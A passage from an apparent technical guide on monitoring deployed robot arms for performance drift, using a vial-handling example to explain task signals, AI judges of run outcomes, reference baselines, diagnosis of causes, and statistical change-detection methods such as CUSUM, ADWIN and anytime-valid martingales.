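Finally, the mix of tasks can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose the vial arm fails on 0.5% of wide vials and 3% of narrow ones. If one vial in ten is narrow, it fails on 0.75% of all vials. If the laboratory changes its supply so that half the vials are narrow, the overall failure rate rises to 1.75%, even though the arm handles each kind as well as before.

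Some physical changes are temporary. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, notes that sensor noise varies with temperature and that motors weaken as a battery discharges. An arm that performs worse every cold morning hasn't drifted, but a laboratory that compares cold mornings with warm afternoons will mistake the difference for drift.

Few measurements track one unchanged policy over months. Shehata reports that his humanoid wandered further than it had three months earlier with the same policy. He suspected the calibration of the joints or the motion sensor but did not isolate the cause. Other endurance tests are much shorter. *Habilis-β* (2026) has robots repeat a task continuously, typically for an hour, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) follows 96 robots through one working day. Tests of that length can reveal overheating or an increasingly untidy workspace,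 but not wear that builds up over months.

### Signals, from task success to camera images

The most direct signals measure what the laboratory cares about but are slow or expensive to collect. Indirect signals are quick and cheap to collect, but they are more likely to change for harmless reasons.

| Signal | Cost to collect | How soon it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Someone or something must judge every run | Slowly when failures are rare |
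| Time and retries | Almost nothing, since the software logs them | Often within tens of runs, because every run gives a number |
| Human interventions | Little, if staff record each one and its reason | About as slowly as success |
| Rule violations and near misses | Engineers must write the rules and may need extra sensors | Sooner than success, if near misses outnumber failures |
| Action distributions | Storage for the commands | Often in the first runs after a change |
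| Observation embeddings | Storage and computing for the images | With the first changed images |

Even large changes in task success take many runs to detect. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* puts the chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40% at about 0.12 with ten runs before and ten after. Success can fall without any fault in the robot when the work gets harder, as with the narrow vials. It can also stay level while the policy gets worse, if the fallback rescues more runs or if vials arrive in the right place with damaged caps. A yes or no for each run is therefore too coarse. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) recommends recording success on each sub-task and progress towards completion.

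Run time and retries often increase before the success rate falls, because an arm that needs three attempts to grip a vial still completes the run. Run time can also rise harmlessly, for example when the laboratory lowers the speed limit near a new workbench. Some failures shorten runs instead. In the robot experiments of *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), most failed placements ended early because the gripper released a cube over the tray and the cube landed beside it. More failures of this kind would shorten the average run, so engineers should time successful runs separately. Failures in those experiments also didn't come in streaks. Placements that followed a failure succeeded 62% of the time, the same as placements overall, so a rule that waited for several failures in a row would have had little to detect.

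The number of human interventions depends on people and procedures as well as on the robot. *Habilis-β* counts an intervention when a task cycle exceeds its time limit or an operator stops the robot, so a shorter limit would raise the count even if the robot had not changed. *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people help several robots at once, needed more interventions than a rival system in the first of three rounds because of the way it rewinds the robot, not because its policy was worse. Over the next two rounds, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the rival. The count can also stay low when it should rise, for instance because staff have grown used to the arm's near misses. In one of the two conditions in *Practice Is Not Free*, five of the six interventions came from a single session, which makes them much weaker evidence than six spread over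 many days.

A rule violation might be a grip force above the limit, and a near miss a force just below it. If the arm comes close to the limit 20 times for every vial it breaks, near misses will reveal a trend much sooner than breakages. Near misses also rise when engineers tighten a limit, or when a more precise version safely moves closer to the rack. They stay level if no rule covers the harm. For example, a limit on peak force won't detect a cap that the arm threads crookedly with normal force.

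Action distributions describe how often the policy commands each movement, speed or grip width. Almost any new version shifts them, usually on purpose, so a shift after activation means little by itself. The third version of Shehata's dance policy tracked its target position worse in simulation, with errors of 0.52 to 0.62 metres, because he had trained it to rely less on the robot's estimate of its position. On the real robot, it did better than its predecessor and achieved the first sustained dance without a safety rope. A shift is more informative when the version hasn't changed. Even then, a wrongly zeroed encoder may leave the commands almost unchanged while the gripper closes a centimetre from the vial.

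An observation embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise a camera image. Embeddings change as soon as the camera is moved, but they also change with something harmless, such as a new cap colour. Similarly, a monitor in Agia's tests flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. Embeddings may not change at all when a motor is weak or the finger pads are smooth, because these faults look normal on camera. They must come from a separate network that stays fixed, because retraining changes the policy's own embeddings.

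Simple image statistics can help detect drift. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* recommends comparing brightness, saturation and white balance with the training recordings. A light meter wasn't enough in that study, because the images taken at the original light level differed more in colour from the training images than those taken in dim light did.

### Who decides that a run succeeded

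In a laboratory test, a person watches each run and records the outcome. Nobody watches 200 transfers a day in the field, so a run there usually has no outcome label unless a sensor, a model or an operator supplies one. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators labelled outcomes for all 96 robots while also monitoring safety and resetting workspaces.

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that records how robot data leads to each new policy and uses AI models to review runs. In a test on 500 real runs of 25 tasks, a vision-language model simply given the video judged the outcome correctly in 78.4% of runs. The full review, which breaks the evidence into parts and pays special attention to the final scene, reached 96.0%, compared with 89.0% without the special attention to the final scene. People agreed with each other on 97.0% of the runs before settling their differences.

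An accuracy of 96% is close to human agreement but still poor for measuring rare failures. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the judge recognises, and *e* the share of good runs that it wrongly marks as failed. The recorded failure rate is

$$q = f s + (1-f)\,e.$$

If the judge is right 96% of the time on good and failed runs alike (*s* = 0.96, *e* = 0.04), then when the vial arm's true failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the recorded rate rises only from 4.5% to 5.8%. The true rate quadruples but the recorded rate grows by less than a third, because most of the recorded failures are good runs that the judge marked as failed.

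Now suppose the arm stays the same but the judge gets slightly worse, and *e* rises from 4% to 6%. The recorded rate goes from 4.5% to about 6.5%, a larger jump than the real deterioration caused. An update to the judging model, a dirty lens, or a new operator with different habits could cause such a change. *ArmnetBench v0.1* lists operators' decisions about when to stop a run as a factor that could affect its failure rates.

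In principle, engineers can correct for a judge's errors by solving for the true rate:

$$f = \frac{q-e}{s-e}.$$

In practice, the laboratory rarely knows *e* well enough. If people check 200 good runs and find that the judge wrongly failed 8, the estimate of *e* is 4%, give or take almost 3 points. That margin is larger than the change the laboratory wants to measure.

Keeping the judge constant and testing it helps more. The laboratory can store a few hundred recordings with agreed labels and have the judge score them again each month to see whether it has changed. This test won't detect a fault that affects only new recordings, such as the dirty lens, so people should also check a random sample of recent runs, including runs without an alarm. If people review only flagged runs, missed failures go unrecorded, and the arm appears to improve when the watcher becomes less sensitive. Comparing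 two judges that use different evidence can also expose errors. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, a judge that read the program's text output accepted a grasp, while one that viewed the video rejected it because the gripper had closed on empty air.

For the vials, a barcode reader and a scale under the destination rack would work better than any of these, since they directly measure whether the right vial arrived and how much it weighs.

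### Six measurements and one distance

Because every signal has blind spots, engineers usually combine several. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues summarise a version's behaviour in six numbers, which they call its behavioural signature:

$$B = (b_1,\ b_2,\ b_3,\ b_4,\ b_5,\ b_6).$$

In order, these are the average success rate, execution time and number of retries, followed by the rates of rule violations, anomalous behavior and recoveries. The system calculates them from recorded runs and measures the change between two versions as a distance, $\Delta_B = d(B_{\text{old}}, B_{\text{new}})$. Qin and colleagues don't specify *d*, although the measured change depends on it.

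They give the example of a new grasping version that grips 40% harder and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. It succeeds more often, and every grasp stays below the hard force limit, but anomalies rise from 5% to 18% of runs. Suppose that this version also raises success from 95% to 98% and cuts the time from 20 to 18 seconds, while the other three numbers stay the same. With ordinary Euclidean distance,

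$$\Delta_B = \sqrt{(-2)^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 2.004.$$

Without the rise in anomalies, the distance would be 2.000. This loss of safety barely changes the distance because time is measured in seconds and the anomaly rate as a fraction. Dividing each number by its normal variation corrects the imbalance, but squaring still removes the sign, so 13 points more anomalies count the same as 13 points fewer. A limit high enough to allow large improvements therefore also allows equally large losses. A signed score is no better, because a gain in success can then cancel a rise in anomalies.

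The same effect appears when Qin and colleagues combine the scores from their four compatibility checks. A candidate that required wider permissions scored only 0.83 on policy compatibility, but its combined score was 0.957, close to the 0.961 and 0.963 of borderline candidates that passed the screening. The system rejected it only because the policy check had its own minimum score.

Violations, anomalies and recoveries therefore need separate limits that no gain elsewhere can offset. Similarly, Qin and colleagues call an upgrade suspicious if success improves while safety-related numbers get sharply worse. The recovery number needs careful interpretation, because a drop may mean that less is going wrong or that the watcher is missing problems. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that averages miss rare events, the order of events and the shape of a movement. For example, a version that crushes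 one vial in 5,000 would barely change the signature.

### Choosing the reference behaviour

A signature means something only in comparison with the reference behaviour, and engineers can fix that reference at activation or let it move.

A moving reference might consist of the previous four weeks. It adapts to new caps and the changing seasons, but it also adapts to slow drift. Suppose the vial arm's slip rate starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a week. Each week's rate is then only 0.125 points above the average of the four weeks before it, or about one extra slip in 1,000 transfers. After 40 weeks the rate has reached 2.5%, five times its starting value, but the weekly difference is still only 0.125 points.

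A fixed reference would show the full rise, but it would also keep signalling every approved change, such as the lower speed limit, until staff started to ignore it. The laboratory can use the moving reference to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to detect slow drift. It can replace the fixed reference only after a person has established why behaviour changed and accepted the reason.

The laboratory also shouldn't record the fixed reference in the week after activation, because any regression in the new version would become part of what counts as normal. Acceptance tests and the previous version's last good weeks are safer sources. The recordings should cover cold mornings, warm afternoons and every kind of vial, with separate figures for each kind, so that a new mix of work doesn't look like drift. When the laboratory replaces its judge, the new one should score the old recordings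 too, so that differences between the judges aren't mistaken for changes in the robot's performance.

### Finding the cause

Once a signal has moved, four comparisons can narrow down the cause. The table shows the results to expect if only one thing has changed.

| Cause | Old inputs replayed through the current software | Old version on the same robot | Other robots with the current version | Fixed test tasks |
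|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Different commands | Works well | Also worse | Worse |
| Stored memory | Same policy output, but perhaps a different choice of skill | Still worse if it uses the current memory | Worse only if they share the memory | Worse where the notes apply |
| Camera or calibration | Same commands | Still worse | Normal | Worse |
| Wear | Same commands | Still worse | Normal, unless equally worn | Worse |
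| Environment | Same commands | Still worse | Worse in the same room | Worse, unless the test area is shielded |
| Mix of tasks | Same commands | Still worse on the new mix | Worse with the same mix | Unchanged |

Replaying old inputs is the easiest comparison because it doesn't use the robot. Engineers feed recorded camera images and joint readings into the current software and compare its commands with those recorded at the time. Policies that choose actions at random need the same random seed, or a batch of samples for each input. The comparison has to include the final motor commands, not just the network's outputs. In Shehata's case the network was intact, so its outputs would have matched even though the wrong settings destabilised the robot. He developed an automatic check that finds such corruption in the policy file before anyone loads it. Replay can't show how a run would have continued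 under the new commands, because the recorded vial doesn't respond to them.

Running the old version on the same robot tests the whole system. Engineers should mix runs of both versions in random order within the same hours. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* tested normal and low light on consecutive days, with the policies in the same order, and lists this as a limitation because it can't separate the effect of light from that of the day. Repairs create a similar problem. In *Practice Is Not Free*, one condition did worse than the other both before a repair (71% against 81%) and after it (60% against 75% and 80%). The repair is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but with five sessions in total, the gap could be chance.

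This comparison can also lead to the wrong diagnosis when two causes interact. If the new version grips more gently, it may work well with fresh pads but fail with worn ones, while the old version works with both. The old version then does better on the same robot, and the laboratory may withdraw the new one when replacing the pads would have been enough. Repeating the comparison with fresh pads would show whether the worn pads contributed to the failures.

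Comparing arms across a fleet can help separate a bad version from a hardware fault without extra tests, since a bad version should affect every arm and a hardware fault only one. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* failed, paused and progressed at different rates, so failures have to be counted per attempt rather than per day. The arms must also share some tasks. *ArmnetBench v0.1* ran each task on only one arm's workstation, so it is unknown whether the results would be the same on another. One workstation's front camera was misaligned for every policy except one, so a better score for that policy could be partly due to the camera alignment.

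Fixed test tasks keep changes in the robot's mix of work from affecting the results. *CLIFT* (2026), a method for repeatedly retraining a humanoid's policy, used the same starting configurations for every version and ran 100 attempts per task in each cycle. Without such control, careless placement can affect results more than the policy version does. *RoboChallenge* (2025) reports that measured success could vary from 0% to 100% with the same props, task and model. Testers who adapted to the policy also biased the results by where they placed the objects, which the paper calls the "sweet-spot effect". Wear on test objects such as cartons also makes the test drift, so the laboratory should keep unused duplicates.

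For the vial arm, 100 ordinary transfers would be too few, because at a failure rate of 2% there is a 13% chance that none of them fails. Harder tests, such as transferring vials that stand a few millimetres off-centre, produce more failures and reveal a loss of precision sooner.

All four comparisons depend on knowing what changed and when. Shehata changed one variable in each of eleven versions and tested every version on the robot, so that any difference could be traced to a single change. The saved training settings later revealed that the noise model that had helped the third version was off in all the later ones, because nobody had re-enabled it after an export. *RoboLineage* guards against such gaps by linking each policy version to the runs, training data, code and evaluations behind it. For the vial arm, the record would also need to include the dates of pad changes, camera cleaning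 and new cap deliveries.

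## Statistical tests for a change in behaviour

A change in a signal prompts a search for a cause, but an unchanged robot also performs worse on some days by chance. The vial laboratory therefore needs a rule for telling chance from drift. Because the laboratory checks its figures every evening, the rule must stay reliable under repeated checks, unlike ordinary significance tests.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

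An ordinary test produces a p-value, the chance of results at least as bad as those observed if the robot had not changed. Suppose engineers plan to test once, after 500 runs, and raise an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. If the robot has not changed, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they instead test ten times, at equal intervals over the 500 runs, and stop at the first p-value below 5%, that chance rises to about 19%.

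If the test is repeated indefinitely as runs accumulate, the probability of at least one false alarm approaches 100%, even when the robot's behaviour has not changed. The number of successes varies randomly around its expected value, typically by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of runs. The test raises an alarm when the deviation exceeds a fixed multiple of that square root, and a random walk eventually exceeds any such multiple.

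The effect is large in realistic samples. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, simulated several rules for stopping early, and even a relatively cautious one had more than twice the intended error rate by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) simulated 10,000 tests of two identical groups with a 10% rate, and the error rate of a continuously monitored test climbed towards 100%. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), Snyder, Hancock and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robot trials when they repeated Barnard's test, a standard comparison of two success rates. They also warn against adding trials to an inconclusive test and running it again, which is another form of repeated checking.

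The laboratory could avoid the problem by checking only once every 1,000 runs, but a fault that began just after a check would go undetected for five days. Sequential tests are designed to account for repeated checks.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence that the success rate has fallen. Let $f_0(X_n)$ be the probability of the outcome of run *n* at the normal success rate, and $f_1(X_n)$ its probability at the reduced rate that the engineers want to detect. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the update as

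$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\}, \qquad \ell(X_n) = \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold *b*. When the success rate is normal, $\ell$ is negative on average, so $W_n$ stays near zero. After the success rate falls, $\ell$ is positive on average and $W_n$ climbs. Because $W_n$ cannot go below zero, a long good record does not delay the detection of a later fault.

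To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, a success adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118 and a failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. One failure therefore cancels out after about six successes, while ten failures in a row take the total from zero to 6.93. Once the success rate has fallen to 80%, the average change per run is

$$0.8 \times (-0.118) + 0.2 \times 0.693 = 0.044.$$

A threshold of *b* = ln(1/α) keeps the long-run false-alarm rate at or below α. For at most one false alarm per 1,000 runs, *b* = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Dividing this threshold by the average increment per run gives an expected delay of roughly 155 runs. The table repeats the calculation for a much larger fall and for the vial arm, whose slips increase from one in 200 to one in 50. Each row uses increments designed for its own change.

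| Fall in success rate | Each success adds | Each failure adds | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | −0.118 | 0.693 | 155 runs |
| 90% to 50% | −0.588 | 1.609 | 14 runs |
| 99.5% to 98% | −0.015 | 1.386 | 540 runs |

CUSUM assumes that runs are independent and that the engineers know the success rates before and after the change. Xie and colleagues report that, under those conditions, a slight variant has the shortest possible worst-case average detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. A Shewhart chart is simpler, but it uses only the current observation or batch, so it detects small changes more slowly.

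The threshold of 6.9 is much stricter than necessary. For the fall from 90% to 80%, a closer calculation gives about 37,000 runs between false alarms and an average delay of about 140 runs. A threshold of about 3.4 would produce roughly one false alarm per 1,000 runs and cut the average delay to about 60 runs. Engineers can find such a value by simulating many sequences of runs at the normal success rate.

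### One robot or fifty

An arm that makes 20 runs a day needs almost eight days for 155 runs. In that time it fails about 31 times, compared with 15 or 16 at its old rate. A fall in its success rate to 50% would show within a day.

If 50 such arms receive the same new version, together they complete 1,000 runs a day. A single CUSUM total for the whole fleet can then detect a fall to 80% after about a sixth of the first day's work, because each arm contributes only three or four of the 155 runs.

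The same pooling hides a fault on one arm. If one arm falls to 80% while the other 49 stay at 90%, the fleet's success rate falls only to 89.8%, and the pooled total still tends towards zero. The laboratory therefore needs a separate total for each arm as well. With 50 totals and a threshold of 6.9, the guarantee would allow one false alarm a day across the fleet. Adding ln 50 to the threshold lowers that limit to one every 50 days, the same as for a single arm, but increases the detection delay for one arm to about 244 of its runs, or 12 days. The laboratory can therefore detect a bad version quickly by pooling results across the fleet, but worn pads on one arm take at least as long to find as they would with only one robot.

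### When the assumed rates are wrong

In a CUSUM designed for a fall to 80%, the average change in the total is zero at a success rate of about 85.5%. If the rate falls only from 90% to 87%, the average change is still negative, so the alarm may not sound for a very long time. A larger fall than expected is less of a problem. If the rate drops to 50%, the total reaches the threshold of 6.9 after about 24 runs, compared with 14 for a CUSUM designed for that fall. Engineers should therefore design for the smallest fall that matters, or run two totals side by side. Raising both thresholds by ln 2 offsets the extra false alarms from the second total, and lengthens the delays only to about 171 runs for a fall to 80% and 15 runs for a fall to 50%.

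Xie and colleagues describe two more general ways to handle an unknown reduced rate. One uses the reduced rate that best fits the recent runs, and the other averages over many possible rates. Neither can usually be calculated by updating a single number after each run, so both need more computation, although limiting the calculation to a recent window reduces the amount.

An error in the normal rate causes more trouble. Suppose the arm succeeded in 45 of 50 acceptance runs, so the engineers enter 90%, but its true rate is 85%. The total then drifts upwards even though the arm's behaviour hasn't changed, typically causing a false alarm within several hundred runs. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses 20,000 simulated sequences for each size of change to study methods that estimate the normal rate during monitoring. The simplest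 precaution is to collect more reference runs before relying on the alarm.

Wrong outcome labels also lengthen the delay. With the 96% accurate judge described earlier, the vial arm's recorded failure rate rises only from about 4.5% to 5.8%. Even if the engineers know these recorded rates exactly, the delay grows from about 540 runs (under three days) to 3,400 (17 days).

### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't need a normal rate or a reduced rate. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users don't have to guess how quickly change will come. ADWIN keeps a window of recent outcomes, and after each run it does the following:

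1. It adds the new outcome to the window.
2. It tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than a limit ε, it reports a change and discards the older part.

For values between 0 and 1, the limit is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac1m = \frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their sum, and δ sets how often the method may err. The factor *n* inside the logarithm allows for the many splits. While the success rate is stable, the window grows and small differences become detectable. After a change, it shrinks to the runs since the change.

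If the success rate in the window has been constant, the chance of a false cut at any given step is at most δ. If the true averages of two parts of the window differ by more than 2ε, the window shrinks with probability at least 1 − δ. Both bounds assume independent runs. They also apply to one step at a time, so δ = 0.05 doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm over a year to 5%.

ADWIN requires fewer assumptions than CUSUM but detects changes more slowly. With 2,000 earlier runs at 90% and δ = 0.05, ADWIN's basic rule needs about 890 runs at 80% before a 10-point difference exceeds the limit. CUSUM needs about 155 when it uses the right rates. Versions of ADWIN that account for the variance of the outcomes are faster. ADWIN suits signals with no obvious normal distribution, such as run time scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

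*FLAME* (2024), a study of drift in distributed learning systems, notes that ADWIN's long windows can reveal gradual change. It also describes KSWIN, a detector that compares the whole distribution of values in two windows and produces many false alarms on strongly periodic data when the window is large. A robot that is slower on cold mornings could trigger such false alarms.

### Tests that allow a decision at any time

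CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but some will occur if monitoring continues long enough. An anytime-valid test gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so engineers can check it after every run and stop whenever they like.

One such test multiplies the probability ratios used in CUSUM and leaves out the floor at zero:

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f_1(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)}, \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

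$M_n$ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the robot has got worse. If the robot is unchanged, the bets are fair and the expected wealth after the next run equals the current wealth. A process with this property is a martingale. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative martingale ever grows by a factor *c*:

$$P(\text{there is an } n \text{ with } M_n \ge c) \le \frac1c.$$

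Raising an alarm at *c* = 20 therefore keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The bound also holds if the robot does better than its normal rate, because the gambler then loses money on average.

The guarantee makes the test slow to detect a change that comes late. After 1,000 normal runs, the logarithm of the wealth averages about −37. If the success rate then falls from 90% to 80%, the test needs about 900 more runs to recover that loss and reach the threshold. The test is therefore most useful just after activation, when any regression in the new version is present from the first run. A method that restarts, such as CUSUM, is better suited to months of monitoring.

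A confidence sequence uses the same principle to estimate the success rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate 95% of the time at one planned look. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain the true rate with probability at least 95%. After *s* successes and *f* failures in *n* runs, one version contains every rate *p* for which

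$$\frac{s!\,f!\,/\,(n+1)!}{p^{s}(1-p)^{f}} < 20.$$

The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence averaged over all possible success rates, and the denominator is its probability at rate *p*. The interval excludes any *p* for which the numerator is at least 20 times the denominator.

Suppose the new version succeeds in 80 of its first 100 runs. The ordinary interval is about 71% to 87%, which excludes the old rate of 90%. The confidence sequence gives 65% to 91%, so the laboratory can't yet conclude that the rate has fallen. If successes continue at 80%, it can conclude this after about 120 runs. The confidence sequence needs more runs because it allows the laboratory to check after each one. This calculation assumes independent runs with a constant success rate, and treats the old rate of 90% as known.

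Simulations support the guarantee. Confidence sequences kept the false positive rate below the 5% limit in the 10,000 comparisons from *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, although the version used there is exact only in large samples. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys with no real effect and tested the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while anytime-valid p-values kept the rate below 5%.

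### Conformal test martingales

A laboratory that monitors grip force or run time can't calculate the ratio in $M_n$ if it doesn't know the probability distribution of its measurements. A conformal test martingale replaces that ratio with a bet on ranks. It uses the same ranking argument as the conformal thresholds for watchers, but applies it to a sequence of runs.

Each run receives a score $v_n$ for how unusual it is, such as the difference between its duration and the normal average. The conformal p-value is the share of scores, including the current one, that are larger than the current score. Random numbers break ties:

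$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i: v_i > v_n\} + u_n\,\#\{i: v_i = v_n\}}{n},$$

where $u_n$ is random between 0 and 1. If the runs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When unusual runs become more common, small p-values do too.

The gambler now bets on small p-values. In *WATCH*, a method for monitoring deployed models, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth after each observation by

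$$h(p) = 1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5),$$

where ε is −1 for a bet on small values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 increases the wealth by 45%, while a p-value of 0.9 reduces it by 40%. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would multiply the wealth by more than 100, and Ville's inequality limits the lifetime chance of reaching that level by accident to 1%. The actual method spreads its wealth over the three bets and shifts it between them according to earlier p-values.

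The basic method responds to any change in the scores, even a harmless one. If the laboratory lowers the arm's speed limit, run times are no longer exchangeable, so the alarm is correct even though nothing has gone wrong. Prinster and colleagues address this by weighting the older observations. When the mix of inputs changes, the weights make the reference data resemble the new mix, and the test then checks whether the model still behaves as expected on it. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. It determines when to start the weighting and helps with diagnosis. If both martingales rise, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main one rises, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

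*WATCH* reports tests on tables of medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, and on images, but not on robots. In one test, the mix of medical records changed harmlessly after 500 of 3,000 observations. The basic martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted martingale did not. On images with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did for the most severe.

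For harmful changes, the average delay was 116 observations on the medical data, 190 on the bicycle data and 173 on the superconductor data. An earlier method that tracks the model's error rate directly had average delays of 537, 603 and 803 observations. These tests allowed a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm. Prinster and colleagues also tried a version that restarts its bets, with false alarms at least 20,000 observations apart on average. Its advantage over a comparable error-tracking method was smaller, and the two performed almost equally on the bicycle data.

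The main test needs the correct answer for each observation, which a robot in the field often lacks. The weighting is also hard to apply to robots, because their inputs are long sequences of images that depend on their own actions. The basic martingale, applied to one logged number per run, would be much easier for the vial laboratory to use. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) continues work on this family of tests.

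### Detecting harmful shifts with a robot arm and a drone

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, tested a method on real robots that raises an alarm only if a new environment makes the policy perform worse. They train the policy in a way that gives an upper bound $\bar C$ on its average cost in the training environments, with 99% confidence. For grasping, the cost is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure. If the average cost over *n* new runs exceeds the bound by τ, the p-value for the claim that nothing has got worse is at most

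$$p \le e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

A policy trained to grasp 500 simulated mugs had a failure-rate bound of 0.1. Five failures in ten grasps exceed this bound by τ = 0.4, which gives a p-value of at most 0.04, low enough for an alarm at the 5% level. A failure rate of 20% gives τ = 0.1, and an alarm would then require about 150 runs. The method can therefore detect severe shifts quickly but needs many more runs to detect small ones. A second version uses confidence intervals to limit both false alarms and missed shifts, and returns "unknown" when the evidence is too weak to decide.

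Farid and colleagues tested the detectors on a real Franka arm by spreading ten mugs over progressively larger areas. The detectors raised an alarm only for the largest area, which was half a metre across. When bowls replaced the mugs, three grasps were enough to raise an alarm. They also tested a small drone flying through obstacles, with ten trials in each setting. A fan blowing at up to about 5 m/s caused an alarm at full strength. Fewer obstacles and narrower gaps did not, although the narrower gaps were harder for the policy.

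The wind test shows an advantage of judging results. The drone's policy received only depth images, which do not show wind, so a detector that relied on the policy's outputs could not have found the cause. In simulation, after a change that barely affected performance, two such detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the new method flagged 0.1%.

The guarantee applies to a batch of runs whose size engineers choose beforehand. Checking after each bowl and stopping at the first alarm brings back the problem of repeated looks. Farid and colleagues leave monitoring during continuous operation to future work. Their training method is another obstacle for a laboratory that uses a large pretrained policy, but the laboratory could instead calculate a bound from a separate set of acceptance runs.

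### Comparing two versions with fewer trials

After an alarm, the laboratory may want to compare the old and new versions on the same arm. Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test called STEP for such comparisons. The engineers choose an acceptable error rate and a maximum number of trials per policy. Before the trials begin, a program works out which counts of successes would justify stopping. It divides the allowed error evenly over the trials and makes this set of counts as large as that allowance permits. The engineers can stop as soon as the observed counts fall within the set. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test makes no decision.

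The table shows their main results. The ranges come from planning for different maximum numbers of trials.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy or condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and later training of one policy, folding a towel, real robot | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Unfamiliar and familiar objects, cleaning a spill, real robot | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
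| More and fewer distracting objects, moving a carrot, real robot | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Octo and OpenVLA, moving a carrot, real robot | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Octo-Small and Octo-Base, three simulated tasks | Gaps of 3, 16 and 30 points | 1,500 in total | 392 in total |

STEP would have saved more than half the towel trials and at least 37 of every 50 spill trials. Two existing sequential tests were about as fast in these easy cases, and one of them needed only 7 trials for the spill task. STEP did better in the harder simulated comparisons, where it needed 392 trials per policy and the other tests needed 554 and 578. Snyder and colleagues report the reduction from 578 to 392 as a 32% saving.

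The two undecided comparisons matter most for detecting regressions. If the true success rates equalled the observed ones, the engineers would have to allow up to 500 trials per policy to reach a confident decision. A new version that succeeds eight or nine percentage points less often can therefore pass an ordinary acceptance test, and "no decision" is poor evidence that the two versions are equally good.

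### Correlated runs and a changing mix of work

All these calculations treat failures as separate pieces of evidence. If one crooked rack makes the arm fail ten times in a row, CUSUM reaches its threshold because of a single problem. Xie and colleagues describe a version for dependent data, which replaces each probability with the probability given all earlier outcomes:

$$Y_i = \ln\frac{f_1(X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})}{f_0(X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})}.$$

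Suppose a rack stays crooked after a failure, so another failure follows half the time, both before and after a regression. The second failure then adds ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and only the first counts as evidence. Scoring failures this way requires a model of how they cluster. It is simpler to count each rack or work session as one observation, but this leaves fewer observations and delays detection. Engineers can also set the threshold by replaying months of normal logs in their original order. They should check for clustering first, since failures in *Practice Is Not Free* did not come in streaks.

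Prinster and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their theory of conformal methods by adding a condition that each observation may depend on which outcomes came before, but not on their order. A robot could break that condition if its last run left the workspace untidy, because the next observation would then depend on which run came last.

A change in the mix of tasks can cause a false alarm even when runs are independent. In the earlier example, a larger share of narrow vials raised the vial arm's overall failure rate from 0.75% to 1.75%. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the original rate would raise an alarm after about a week, although the arm had not changed.

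Hospitals have the same difficulty when their patients differ in risk. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM in which each patient has an individual probability of a bad outcome. For a robot, let $p_i$ be the normal failure probability for the kind of task in run *i*. To detect a doubling of the odds of failure, the increments are

$$\text{failure: } \ln\frac{2}{1+p_i}, \qquad \text{success: } -\ln(1+p_i).$$

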